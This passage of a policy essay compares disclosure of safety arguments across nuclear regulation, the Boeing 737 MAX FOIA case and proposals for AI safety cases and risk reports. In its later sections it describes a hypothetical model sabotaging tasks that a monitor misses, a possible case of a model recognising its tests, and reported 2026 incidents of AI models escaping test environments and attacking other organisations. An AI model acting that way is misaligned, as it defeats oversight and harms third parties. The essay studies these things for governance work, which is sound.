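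Norman Lauben, a member of the task force, also had doubts. He testified that if one variable in the computer programs were 20 per cent lower, a cooling system that met the criteria might not prevent a meltdown. Other witnesses thought an error of that size was within the uncertainty of the measurements. The task force's chairman, Stephen Hanauer, disagreed with Lauben about the risk, but conceded under questioning that Lauben understood that part of the problem better than he did.

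P. L. Rittenhouse, the Oak Ridge scientist who had worked on fuel-rod failure, read out the names of 28 colleagues who he said shared his concerns. One of them, William Cottrell, ran the laboratory's nuclear safety programme and had written to AEC headquarters that his group was not certain the criteria would ensure effective cooling. One of Cottrell's superiors had asked for the letter back, calling it a draft, but Cottrell testified that it was not one.

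The dissenters took a risk by speaking. The AEC moved Rosen to an advisory post in January 1972, and Colmar asked for a transfer. Curtis Haire, who managed safety research for the AEC's main contractor in Idaho, testified that the AEC had made his laboratory remove almost all discussion of what its failed tests meant for real reactors. His employer later moved him to a different job but denied that this was a reprisal.

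The AEC's advisory committee on reactor safety was more confident. It did not testify in person, but it said in a written answer that reactors could operate without undue risk if the AEC used the criteria appropriately, even though some parts of the calculations had not been proven cautious enough.

Outsiders mainly showed that the AEC's specialists disagreed and that officials had gone ahead without resolving the dispute. Kendall himself said the experts at Oak Ridge knew enough but were not being heard. Confidential review alone might not have helped, since the task force already had Rosen's memo when the AEC adopted the interim criteria. Publishing only the final safety documents wouldn't have revealed the problem either, since much of the evidence came from internal memos and questioning staff.

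### How the limits changed

The Commission issued its decision on 28 December 1973 and published the final rule in the Federal Register (1974).

| Subject | Interim criteria, 1971 | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Highest calculated cladding temperature | 2,300°F (1,260°C) | 2,200°F (1,204°C) |
| Oxidation of the cladding | No separate limit | At most 17 per cent of its thickness at any point |
| Hydrogen from cladding reacting with water or steam | A limit, which the AEC kept with some rewording | At most 1 per cent of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted |
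| Swelling and bursting of the cladding | No explicit requirement to include them | Companies must include them wherever their calculations predict them |

The last change directly addressed UCS's complaint about the shape of the core. The lower temperature limit came from tests at Oak Ridge. Hot steam oxidises the cladding and makes it brittle, so a fuel rod that survives the heat can still break apart when emergency water cools it. Researchers slowly crushed six samples that had spent only two minutes at 2,400°F, and all six broke without bending first. The AEC's staff thought 2,300°F was low enough to prevent melting, but wanted the lower limit because of the brittleness.

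The manufacturers and electricity companies argued that these tests did not justify the reduction. In their closing statements, all the manufacturers except General Electric wanted weaker criteria than the interim ones, and General Electric opposed making the interim criteria stricter. The proposals in the record ranged from a limit of 2,700°F to a near-halt in licensing. Kendall called the changes largely "cosmetic", because nobody yet had the basic knowledge to be sure that emergency cooling would work in a large reactor. The Commission thought that the new limits left a substantial margin and that the core would suffer very little damage in such an accident.

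### Cost and delay

The hearing lasted 125 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The AEC's staff complained that participants had spent too much time on side issues and "seemingly interminable arguments" between lawyers. By the staff's count, the coalition used more than 50 of the first 122 days to question other participants' witnesses.

Each month's delay in starting new reactors would have cost electricity companies millions of dollars. Stricter criteria could also have reduced output. The AEC's staff thought some reactors might have to run at up to 20 per cent below full power until their owners upgraded the cooling systems, though others doubted this. A typical plant produced about a billion watts, enough for nearly a million people, so a 20 per cent cut would have removed enough electricity for nearly 200,000.

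The AEC avoided much of this cost by not waiting for the hearing to end. In autumn 1972, it told local boards to disregard the cooling dispute and proceed with licensing 17 new plants. Kendall concluded that the AEC had used the national hearing mainly to keep the question out of the local ones. Critics also asked the AEC to shut down or reduce the power of 20 plants, and it refused. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975). The final rule gave the owners of existing plants about six months to submit new calculations and let them ask for extensions or exemptions.

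The rule also created work. In a later paper, *Revision of the ECCS Rule Contained in Appendix K and Section 50.46*, NRC staff asked the Commission to propose changes to reflect newer research, and raised the possibility of letting companies correct some calculations without redoing the whole analysis.

### Documents withdrawn after September 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC realised that its public records included descriptions and drawings of nuclear sites that could help an attacker. It shut down its website in October and reviewed thousands of documents. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service, a group critical of the industry, protested. The website returned on 17 October, but according to an NRC presentation, staff restored its contents only gradually, and calls and emails from people looking for information doubled.

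The NRC kept some material offline permanently or for a long time. Its chairman, Nils Diaz, listed the categories in a 2004 letter to Edward Markey, a member of Congress. They included emergency plans, data on spent fuel pools, risk models and procedures for abnormal conditions. An outside engineer would want much of this material to check whether a plant was safe, so security redactions can remove important safety information even when they are justified. Markey had asked for a list of the withdrawn documents in November 2001. The NRC promised him a list of categories in March 2002 but did not send it until December 2004, and he still did not receive the titles of individual documents.

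On 25 October 2004, the NRC announced (2004) that it was suspending its whole online library for another security review. This closed public access to more than 700,000 documents, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Blocks Website Access to Records* (2004). Diaz said that the agency had learned of sensitive documents about research reactors and nuclear materials, and could not quickly remove them separately. Critics thought the agency was reacting to an NBC report that documents useful to terrorists were still online.

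The test for withholding a document was also unclear. An NRC spokesman said in *NRC yanks online docket amid terror concerns* (Route Fifty, 2004) that the agency withheld information that could reasonably be expected to help terrorists. *NRC library goes off-line* (Nextgov, 2004) described the standard as covering anything that could "conceivably" be useful to a terrorist. The second test is much broader, since almost any drawing of a reactor could conceivably help an attacker.

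Lochbaum agreed that the NRC should remove sensitive documents, and said UCS had often alerted it to unsuitable ones. But he objected to closing the whole library during the review. The NRC had allowed all 103 American power reactors to keep running while it reviewed their security, and even while their owners fixed the weaknesses it found. He argued that it could likewise keep its documents public while reviewing them, or else suspend non-essential licensing until the public could read them again.

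The NRC continued licensing. It offered urgent documents on request and accepted that some cases might need more time. By 16 November 2004, it had restored many of the documents that people needed for hearings. Diaz said the industry had received no special access to the library in the meantime. But companies still had the documents about their own plants, while their critics had to ask for them.

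### Britain's Generic Design Assessment

In Britain, reactor vendors publish their own safety submissions. The Environment Agency's *New nuclear power plants* describes the Generic Design Assessment, which regulators use to decide whether a reactor design is acceptable for use in the country, but not to approve a power station at a particular site. The vendor must set up a website for its safety, security and environmental submissions, and may leave out commercially confidential information, sensitive nuclear information and material subject to export controls.

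Anyone may comment, and under the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Generic Design Assessment (GDA) Comments Process* (2023), the vendor should reply within 30 days or explain when it will. If it cannot answer fully for commercial or security reasons, it should say as much as it can and explain the omission. The regulators receive the comments and replies and can use them in their own assessment. They also decide whether the vendor must answer a comment that the vendor considers irrelevant. The Environment Agency's *New nuclear power stations* (2025) keeps the same basic duties to publish and respond.

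Few people have taken part in the comment processes. The one for the UK HPR1000, a design from a joint venture between the energy companies EDF and CGN, opened in November 2017 and drew just over 70 responses. Bradwell B's *Comments process on UK HPR1000 nuclear technology ends*, a press release from the project that hoped to build the reactor, described this as similar to earlier assessments. By comparison, a single Australian seismic survey attracted 20,000 submissions. People asked about subjects including waste, climate change and the management of the design. In *Common comment themes*, the vendor said some comments fell outside the scope of the assessment, which did not cover national nuclear policy or the choice of sites.

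The Environment Agency also held a consultation and published all 52 responses in July 2021. Its consultation document had already listed six potential issues that would need resolving before construction, and 45 less urgent findings. The agency later answered the points raised and updated eight assessment reports, according to its *Generic design assessment of the UK HPR1000 reactor*. The regulators concluded that the design was suitable for construction, but it is not clear that any public comment changed their assessment.

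British commenters also had much less power than the coalition had in 1972. When Milton Shaw, the AEC's head of reactor development, testified that the interim criteria were adequate, Ford asked him which documents he had consulted. Shaw could not recall any, and Ford could keep pressing him. Someone who comments on a British design receives one written reply and has to submit a new comment to challenge it.

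## The Boeing 737 MAX: a confidential safety analysis and the lawsuit to open it

An American aircraft manufacturer has to convince the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that a new design is safe, much as a power company has to convince the NRC. But the FAA does not publish manufacturers' safety analyses. Boeing and the FAA kept the analyses for the 737 MAX, an airliner the FAA approved in March 2017, confidential. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. When the FAA began reviewing Boeing's repairs, a passengers' group sued to see the documents.

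### What MCAS did

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had, and had to mount them further forward and higher on the wings. This made the aircraft more likely to stall, or lose lift, in certain manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed the aircraft meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down.

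The fullest account of what went wrong is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both fatal flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. On the Lion Air flight in Indonesia, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. An earlier version of MCAS, which Boeing built for an Air Force tanker, used at least two sensors, and pilots could turn it off by pulling back on the stick.

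### How Boeing staff came to approve the analysis

Boeing wrote the safety analyses, and its employees approved some of them on the FAA's behalf. The FAA allows certain company employees, called authorised representatives, to check their employer's work for the agency. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

The FAA at first kept responsibility for approving two safety analyses that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted one and delegated the approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the latest version of the other because some information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version. It certified the aircraft two months later.

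By then, Boeing had changed MCAS. The original design let it move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at higher speeds. In March 2016, managers approved a redesign that let it act at low speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. Within hours, an FAA official who did not know about the redesign agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

Boeing had a financial reason to play down MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. At a 2013 meeting, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing function, because presenting it as new might have "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed with the plan.

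Boeing told the House committee that it had informed the FAA of the wider operating range many times, and that FAA staff had seen the new version in flight tests. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or a preliminary safety assessment to describe the wider range.

### Which assumptions failed, and who knew

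Boeing did not rate a false activation of MCAS as dangerous enough to require a second sensor. It based that rating on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. Boeing employees had seen evidence against this and related assumptions.

| Assumption | What people at Boeing knew | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots would respond to a false activation in about four seconds | In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". At least four authorised representatives knew | House staff found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA |
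| MCAS could safely rely on one sensor | An authorised representative asked in December 2015 whether a single sensor failure would make MCAS vulnerable | The international panel found that Boeing's filings would not have made the FAA's technical staff aware of the sensor inputs |
| Pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly | After a test flight in June 2016, an engineer wrote that a pilot fighting MCAS could end up with the stabiliser badly out of position, but did not consider this a safety issue | The authorised representative who raised concerns about the flight did not pass them on |

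Boeing said it had no duty to give the FAA the simulator result. It also said its engineers and pilots had concluded that a crew could manage repeated activation with well-understood techniques. Some senior people at Boeing were also uninformed. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told House staff that he did not know about the single sensor, the repeated activations or the simulator result when he approved the redesign.

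House staff blamed Boeing for faulty assumptions and for concealing information, and the FAA for grossly insufficient oversight. The international panel thought that if the FAA's technical staff had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded a separate paper on it and discovered that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' controls. But in an unfinished review after the first crash, the FAA found gaps in what Boeing had supplied and no breach of FAA rules.

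Boeing also admitted to deceiving the FAA. Judge Tatel (2023) recounts in *Flyers Rights Education Fund v. Federal Aviation Administration* that a Boeing employee discovered MCAS could activate at ordinary flying speeds. Boeing nevertheless reminded the FAA that the agency had agreed to leave MCAS out of a report on pilot training, on the grounds that MCAS operated only outside normal flight.

### Whether publication would have exposed the fault

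Outsiders could have challenged some of Boeing's assumptions using public information. The FAA's published guidance already used the four-second response time, so a psychologist or an experienced pilot could have questioned it. The sensors' poor record was also public. CNN later searched an FAA database and found at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment. Anyone who knew that MCAS relied on one such sensor had good reason to ask what would happen when it failed.

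But Boeing's filings probably would not have told outside readers enough to ask that question. The FAA's unfinished review concluded that an independent reviewer working from the safety analysis alone could not have assessed it effectively or understood how MCAS interacted with other systems. If the analysis had been published, a patient engineer might have insisted on a clearer one, as UCS's physicists did with emergency cooling. Most readers, like the FAA, would probably have missed the problem.

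Publishing the filings would not have revealed the ten-second simulator test, because Boeing had not told the FAA about it. The test appeared in at least six versions of an internal Boeing document between 2015 and 2018. House staff learned of such records only after obtaining about 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. An AI developer could likewise publish everything it sent to a regulator and still leave out a test in which its model behaved badly. A reviewer would need access to the company's internal records and staff to find that test.

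Publication might have helped pilots most, because few of them knew that MCAS existed. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault. A third pilot riding in the cockpit told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know about it.

Even so, telling airlines about MCAS did not prevent the second crash, in Ethiopia. Boeing had sent them technical details four months earlier, in November 2018, but it had not fixed the software, and airlines kept flying the aircraft.

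### The request for the repair documents

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019. In October, the Flyers Rights Education Fund, a passengers' group, and its president, Paul Hudson, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for records of the proposed repairs. They sued in December. Judge Kollar-Kotelly (2021) writes in *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc. et al. v. Federal Aviation Administration* that the FAA first found 49,000 pages, and that the group then agreed to narrow its request to the documents the FAA would rely on in deciding whether the aircraft could fly again. These initially came to 86 records totalling 9,443 pages.

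Boeing proposed the first redactions, objecting to the release of information in 76 documents. FAA specialists reviewed the objections and agreed with the vast majority, and Boeing withdrew the ones the FAA disputed. By October 2020 the list had grown to 108 documents. The FAA released five in full, 22 with only the names of lower-level Boeing employees removed, and 38 with redactions for confidential commercial information. It withheld 37 entirely.

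The FAA allowed the aircraft back into service in November 2020, after a 20-month review. Boeing had changed the software and hardware, revised the manuals and proposed new training. The FAA published a summary of its review and described parts of the safety analysis in plain language, but kept the underlying technical analysis confidential.

### How Exemption 4 works

Exemption 4 of FOIA lets agencies withhold trade secrets, and commercial or financial information that they obtained from outside the government and that is "privileged or confidential". An agency must still release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt material.

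For decades, federal appeals courts generally treated business information as confidential only if releasing it would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement in June 2019, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Supreme Court Invalidates the Requirement to Show "Substantial Competitive Harm"* (2019) explains. In that case, a newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much individual grocery shops received from food stamps. The department lost in the trial court and declined to appeal, so the Food Marketing Institute, a grocers' trade association, took over the case, according to FDLI's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2020).

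The institute won by six votes to three. Under the new test, information is confidential at least when it meets two conditions:

1. The owner customarily and actually keeps it private.
2. The owner gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

The Court left open whether the second condition is always necessary. Under the older test, a judge would have asked how much a rival could gain from reading Boeing's analysis of a sensor failure. Now the judge mainly asks whether Boeing kept the analysis private and whether the FAA had led it to expect confidentiality.

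### How the courts applied the test

Flyers Rights accepted that Boeing kept most of the material private, but argued that Boeing's methods of showing compliance with FAA rules were an exception because many such methods are public. Kollar-Kotelly found that Boeing had developed its own methods for the 737 MAX and kept them secret. She also rejected the argument that the FAA had given up confidentiality by describing the safety analysis in layman's terms, because the withheld version contained technical details of Boeing's software.

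The dispute then depended on whether the FAA had assured Boeing that the documents would stay private. The FAA's standing instructions forbid staff to release a manufacturer's proprietary data without the manufacturer's written permission. The agency also had a 1982 agreement with Boeing and had long kept such documents confidential.

Flyers Rights countered by citing statements the FAA and Boeing had made after the crashes. Stephen Dickson, the head of the FAA, told Congress that "transparency, open and honest communication" would help restore public trust, and that the agency welcomed scrutiny of its procedures. Boeing's chief executive promised "the most open book the world has ever seen on this subject". Neither court was persuaded. In the June 2023 appeal decision, Tatel wrote that the statements fell far short of an explicit promise to release the disputed documents.

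Flyers Rights also wanted four documents containing the FAA's own comments, since those comments had not come from Boeing. But Tatel held that an agency can withhold its own words if they would reveal a company's confidential information. The FAA withheld two of the documents completely and redacted the other two.

The group also asked for any parts that could be released separately, without success. Boeing had argued that even tables of contents could show competitors how it obtained certification. The FAA said that anything more it could release would be only meaningless sentences or fragments, and the courts accepted its explanation.

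### The experts' case and the argument for candour

Six aviation safety experts supporting Flyers Rights told the court that without the withheld information they could not express any view on whether the 737 MAX was safe. In March 2023, more than two years after the aircraft returned to service, Hudson said in *FlyersRights.org Files Boeing 737 MAX Freedom of Information Act Lawsuit Reply Brief* (2023) that independent experts still could not tell. Outsiders had to rely on the judgement of the same two organisations that had missed the original fault, though this does not show that the repair was inadequate.

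Kollar-Kotelly said she appreciated the wish for an independent analysis, but held that the documents' importance had no bearing on whether FOIA required their release. The NRC, by contrast, can weigh the public's right to know against the harm to the company. FOIA also has no equivalent of the NRC's protective orders, so the six experts could not offer to keep Boeing's secrets in return for access.

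Boeing and the FAA argued that disclosure would harm Boeing's competitive position by revealing its design details, test processes and certification methods. Neither court relied on the broader argument that confidentiality makes companies more candid. The history of MCAS gives that argument little support, because Boeing did not share the simulator result even though it could expect the FAA to keep its filings private. A manufacturer needs the FAA's approval to sell an aircraft, so it cannot refuse to supply what the rules require. The argument is stronger when a company volunteers information, because it can stop doing so without losing permission to sell its product.

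### What the ruling means for an AI safety argument

Before the appeal hearing, Flyers Rights warned in *Boeing 737 MAX Documents FOIA Oral Argument on Thursday, April 20* that access to safety data at every federal agency was at risk. The appeals court's decision binds only federal courts in Washington, DC, but the Supreme Court's test applies nationwide. If an AI developer keeps its safety argument private and gives it to a federal agency that has promised confidentiality, the agency can probably withhold most of it.

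In the earlier example of model M, the agency might be able to withhold the wording of the four sub-claims if the developer could show that the wording revealed its methods. The agency might also be able to withhold its reviewers' criticisms. The public would then know that the agency had approved M, but not whether its reviewers had doubts about the monitoring system.

A developer would have difficulty claiming confidentiality for anything it had already published. But publishing would not force its competitors to disclose similar material, because courts look at how the particular company treats the information, not at the industry's usual practice. A developer that has always kept its safety arguments secret would therefore have a stronger claim to confidentiality than one that usually publishes them.

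An agency that wants to publish safety arguments should say so before it receives them. The FAA did not dispute that Boeing would have lost its claim to confidentiality if the agency had explicitly said beforehand that it would release the information. An agency reviewing AI models could tell developers in its submission rules that it will publish the main claims and its own conclusions, and ask them to put trade secrets in a separate document, as the NRC does.

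## Proposals for publishing AI safety arguments, 2024 to 2026

In 2024, an American AI developer could release a new model without permission from any federal agency, whereas Boeing had needed the FAA's approval to sell the 737 MAX. No federal rule required AI developers to write a safety argument either. Proposals for disclosure therefore began as voluntary promises and ideas for new laws.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to tell the public how they assess and limit severe risks. But a company could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. The companies would still share more detail with trusted parties, including their home governments, "as appropriate".

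The commercial exception, like the NRC's rule for trade secrets, requires weighing a company's interest in secrecy against the public's interest in knowing. But an AI company does this weighing itself, whereas the NRC does it for a nuclear plant. The commitments also don't specify when a government should receive the extra detail. In the earlier example of model M, a government scientist could make the most use of the safety case before the company's safety team starts using M. If the company shared the safety case only when it released M to customers, it might already have used M for internal research for months.

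### Publishing the argument or the procedure

In October 2024, Time magazine published an article by Dean Ball, a policy writer often critical of AI regulation, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who had become a critic of the company. They wanted frontier developers to publish their safety cases with any intellectual property redacted. Scientists and the public would check the safety cases, but they could not tell whether a redaction had removed something important unless someone independent had read the full text.

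Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed a more modest duty, for the largest developers only. It suggested possible thresholds of about $100 million in yearly revenue, or about $1 billion in yearly spending on research or capital. Each developer would publish its frontier AI framework, covering risks such as biological weapons and misaligned models acting on their own. When it deployed a model, it would also publish a system card summarising the tests, their results and any safeguards the model needed.

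Under Anthropic's proposal, companies could make "reasonable" redactions to their published safety frameworks to protect sensitive information. They could also remove details from system cards that would endanger the public or the model's security. Each company would certify that it was following its framework, and lying about this would be illegal. Anthropic expected existing whistleblower laws to protect employees who reported such a lie, so a company's own staff would do much of the checking.

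Neither document has to contain an argument that the model is safe. M's developer could publish a rule that new models must undergo sabotage tests, and later report that M passed all 3,000. The developer would not have to explain why 3,000 tests were enough, or why staff would notice the two acts of sabotage that the monitor missed. A ban on lying also achieves little if the developer commits to little in its framework. Anthropic wanted the requirements to stay light because standards were still developing and test methods could be out of date within months. California adopted a law with several of these features later in 2025.

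### Greenblatt's risk reports

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, thought developers should publish the evidence about risk instead of concentrating on an argument for safety. His 2025 *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* calls for a risk report containing all the significant evidence a reader would need to estimate a company's current and near-future risk. The report would cover misbehaviour by models, security failures, mistakes by the company and any commitments it had broken. It would also include interviews with employees and identify dangers the company lacked the evidence to rule out. Its authors could leave readers to judge the overall level of risk.

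A risk report on M might contain things that a safety case would leave out. For example, if one engineer suspects that M recognised some of the tests and another disagrees, someone writing a safety case has little reason to mention the suspicion, but a risk report should record both opinions. A company can also write risk reports on a regular schedule, so the reports can cover a model that staff use internally for months before its release.

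Greenblatt expected companies to redact these reports under a policy they would publish. Redactions should mainly cover valuable intellectual property with little bearing on risk, and possibly very dangerous information hazards. The company would have to clearly flag any redaction that hid something important for judging the risk.

Outside reviewers with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest would read the full report, and their names would be public. They would say whether the company had followed its redaction policy, whether particular redactions were reasonable, and whether the redactions removed key evidence of risk. A company could follow its policy and still remove key evidence. For example, if the policy let M's developer remove every detail about monitoring, the developer could delete the monitor's catch rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since reviewed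 the redactions in some of Anthropic's risk reports.

The reviewers could also ask for more information and publish their own view of the risk, after the company had a chance to respond. Greenblatt thought that, ideally, outsiders with the same access as employees would write the report themselves. He also suggested letting several groups with different views review it, to reduce the danger of one regulator's judgement deciding everything. To qualify, a group might put down a large deposit or collect signatures, show that it could keep secrets, and have its members agree not to take money from AI companies for five years.

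He admitted the full system would be somewhat expensive and complex. He was willing to start with voluntary trials in which the company could stop the reviewers' report from being shared. The full version might begin once AI could speed up algorithmic progress by about half, or do some entry-level technical jobs.

### Whether developers should have to argue for safety

Greenblatt worried that asking researchers to write a safety case would push them to look for reasons the model is safe, and that they would be under pressure to make the company look good. He thought the company very likely wouldn't stop if they failed to produce a convincing case, so the document would end up justifying a decision executives had already made. He didn't expect companies to write serious safety cases about the risks that worried him most, so readers would learn more from the underlying evidence.

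The first worry gets some support from the offshore companies' reliance on theoretical risk assessments and from the "paper safety" that Feakins and his co-authors warn about. But employees who write a risk report have the same employer and many of the same incentives. Greenblatt accepts that they could face strong pressure to play down problems. Requiring the report to include the best arguments on both sides probably makes playing them down harder, though it is unclear by how much.

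OpenAI's recent history gives mixed evidence on whether companies would go ahead anyway. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, which carries reporting by The New York Times, describes emails from two employees who thought the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. Months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environments and attacked other organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI said it took safety concerns seriously.

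In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, as OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains. So a company may stop voluntarily, at least after a public embarrassment, but it is harder to know whether it would stop just because its written argument was weak.

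Greenblatt also presents the main objection to his own proposal, which is that the developer should have to prove its model is safe. A company that only has to report evidence can proceed without a good reason to believe that doing so is safe. This matters most when there is little evidence, especially since companies can hide bad results or avoid looking for them. People may also be more likely to want a pause if they hear that a company cannot show its model is safe than if they hear only that there is no compelling evidence of danger.

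For example, suppose the company had run only 300 tests on M instead of 3,000, and again found no sabotage. A model that sabotages one task in 100 would pass all 300 about one time in twenty, since 0.99 to the power 300 is roughly 0.05. The tests would therefore support an upper bound no lower than one in 100, or about 200 acts of sabotage in 20,000 tasks instead of 20. The company could not support its claim of at most one in 1,000, so its safety case would fail. In a risk report, the result would still be "no sabotage found", and readers would have to do the calculation to see how weak it was.

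Greenblatt agrees that the burden of proof should be on developers, and that people should object when the developer of a highly capable model cannot show that the risk from misalignment is low. But he expects emphasising safety cases to produce bad ones, and doubts that pointing out their flaws would trigger strong action. He wants companies to say when they can no longer argue convincingly for a high degree of safety. He is also open to including a safety case in the risk report so that reviewers can criticise it.

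His reply is persuasive when public criticism is the only penalty for a weak argument, but less so when a regulator can refuse permission. HSE can keep an oil platform closed until the operator improves its safety case, even if the public never hears about the dispute. Without a regulator like that for AI, a risk report that includes a safety case seems the better choice, because readers would still have the evidence if the argument turned out to be bad.

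### Evidence that companies avoid finding

Safety cases and risk reports both depend on the company to collect evidence against itself. According to Redwood Research's proposal, a focus on safety cases could make employees less likely to look for signs of risk, though Greenblatt thought risk reports might have the same effect. A company that has to publish its failures can find fewer of them by running fewer tests, and its staff can discuss their doubts in person to avoid leaving a record. Charnock and colleagues worry that courts could order evaluators to hand over their records, and this risk gives companies a similar reason to avoid outside evaluations.

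Bringing outsiders into the company might not solve this. Greenblatt guessed that outsiders would be less likely than employees to leak, but thought companies might trust them less. Managers might share less bad news even with their own staff if they expected it to appear in an outsider's report.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, writes that OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. The stated reason was that they had inappropriately shared information in an outside collaboration on safety. He leaves open whether the dismissals were justified, but thinks they could discourage other employees from talking to outside evaluators.

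Automatic records can help, because they do not depend on anyone choosing to write down a problem. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes OpenAI's recommendation to store its AI agents' transcripts in a form that nobody can alter. An investigator could then look for failures that staff had missed or ignored, if the company allowed access.

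### OpenAI's safety cases for training

The recommendation about transcripts comes from OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, early guidelines from 28 September 2026. OpenAI said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing well. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

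*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by the journalist 卜, describes how OpenAI reviews the safety case for a training run. The documentation has to explain how the company trains the model to behave as intended, confines it during training and monitors it. Another employee then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately and writes a dissenting report. The training team must answer the report. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the safety case, and any one of them can veto the run.

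This addresses Greenblatt's worry about one-sided writing by making someone responsible for the opposing argument. However, the critic and the leaders with a veto still work for the company. The dissenting report would be especially useful to outside reviewers because it would show which objections the company knew about and how it answered them.

The guidelines provide for confidential review by internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, which would see the safety case, and by auditors, who would have enough access to check it. The public would receive the findings of completed investigations into serious incidents. As with offshore oil, outsiders would mostly learn about a weak safety case after something had gone wrong. OpenAI's arrangement also lacks a government regulator that has to accept the safety case.

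The guidelines cover training with reinforcement learning but not the use of models inside the company or by customers, so they would not cover M's six months with the safety team. By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. Its internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so the company can choose when the group does so.

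On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all leading developers agree on capability limits for their models. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before crossing one. They argued that common standards would let a company be careful without losing ground to its rivals.

OpenAI's proposal for limits and safeguards on superintelligence leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and published its own models' scores. But it calculated the scores on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them, which limits the value of publishing them.

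### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company with the same access as employees. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators with that access could check whether a company had left evidence out of its safety argument, as Boeing left out its ten-second simulator test.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack had already shown the limits of a short visit. Two METR researchers and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Greenblatt said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

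On 22 September, OpenAI set out the areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and the principles they should follow. One principle was that companies should have time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay is reasonable if an assessor has found a way past a model's monitor. It makes less sense if the assessor has found that the company tested the model badly, because publishing that would not help an attacker.

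OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers | Whether OpenAI's models try to undermine efforts to align or control them, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its priorities within the agreed run and access; narrower than it had proposed |
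| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | Six weeks from early December; a public report on released models only |
| Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models | Training runs and ways to correct bad behaviour | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

At least one of the four will read parts of the safety argument itself. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff may review safety case documentation, some alignment tests and many transcripts. They will also see the written reasoning of several models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

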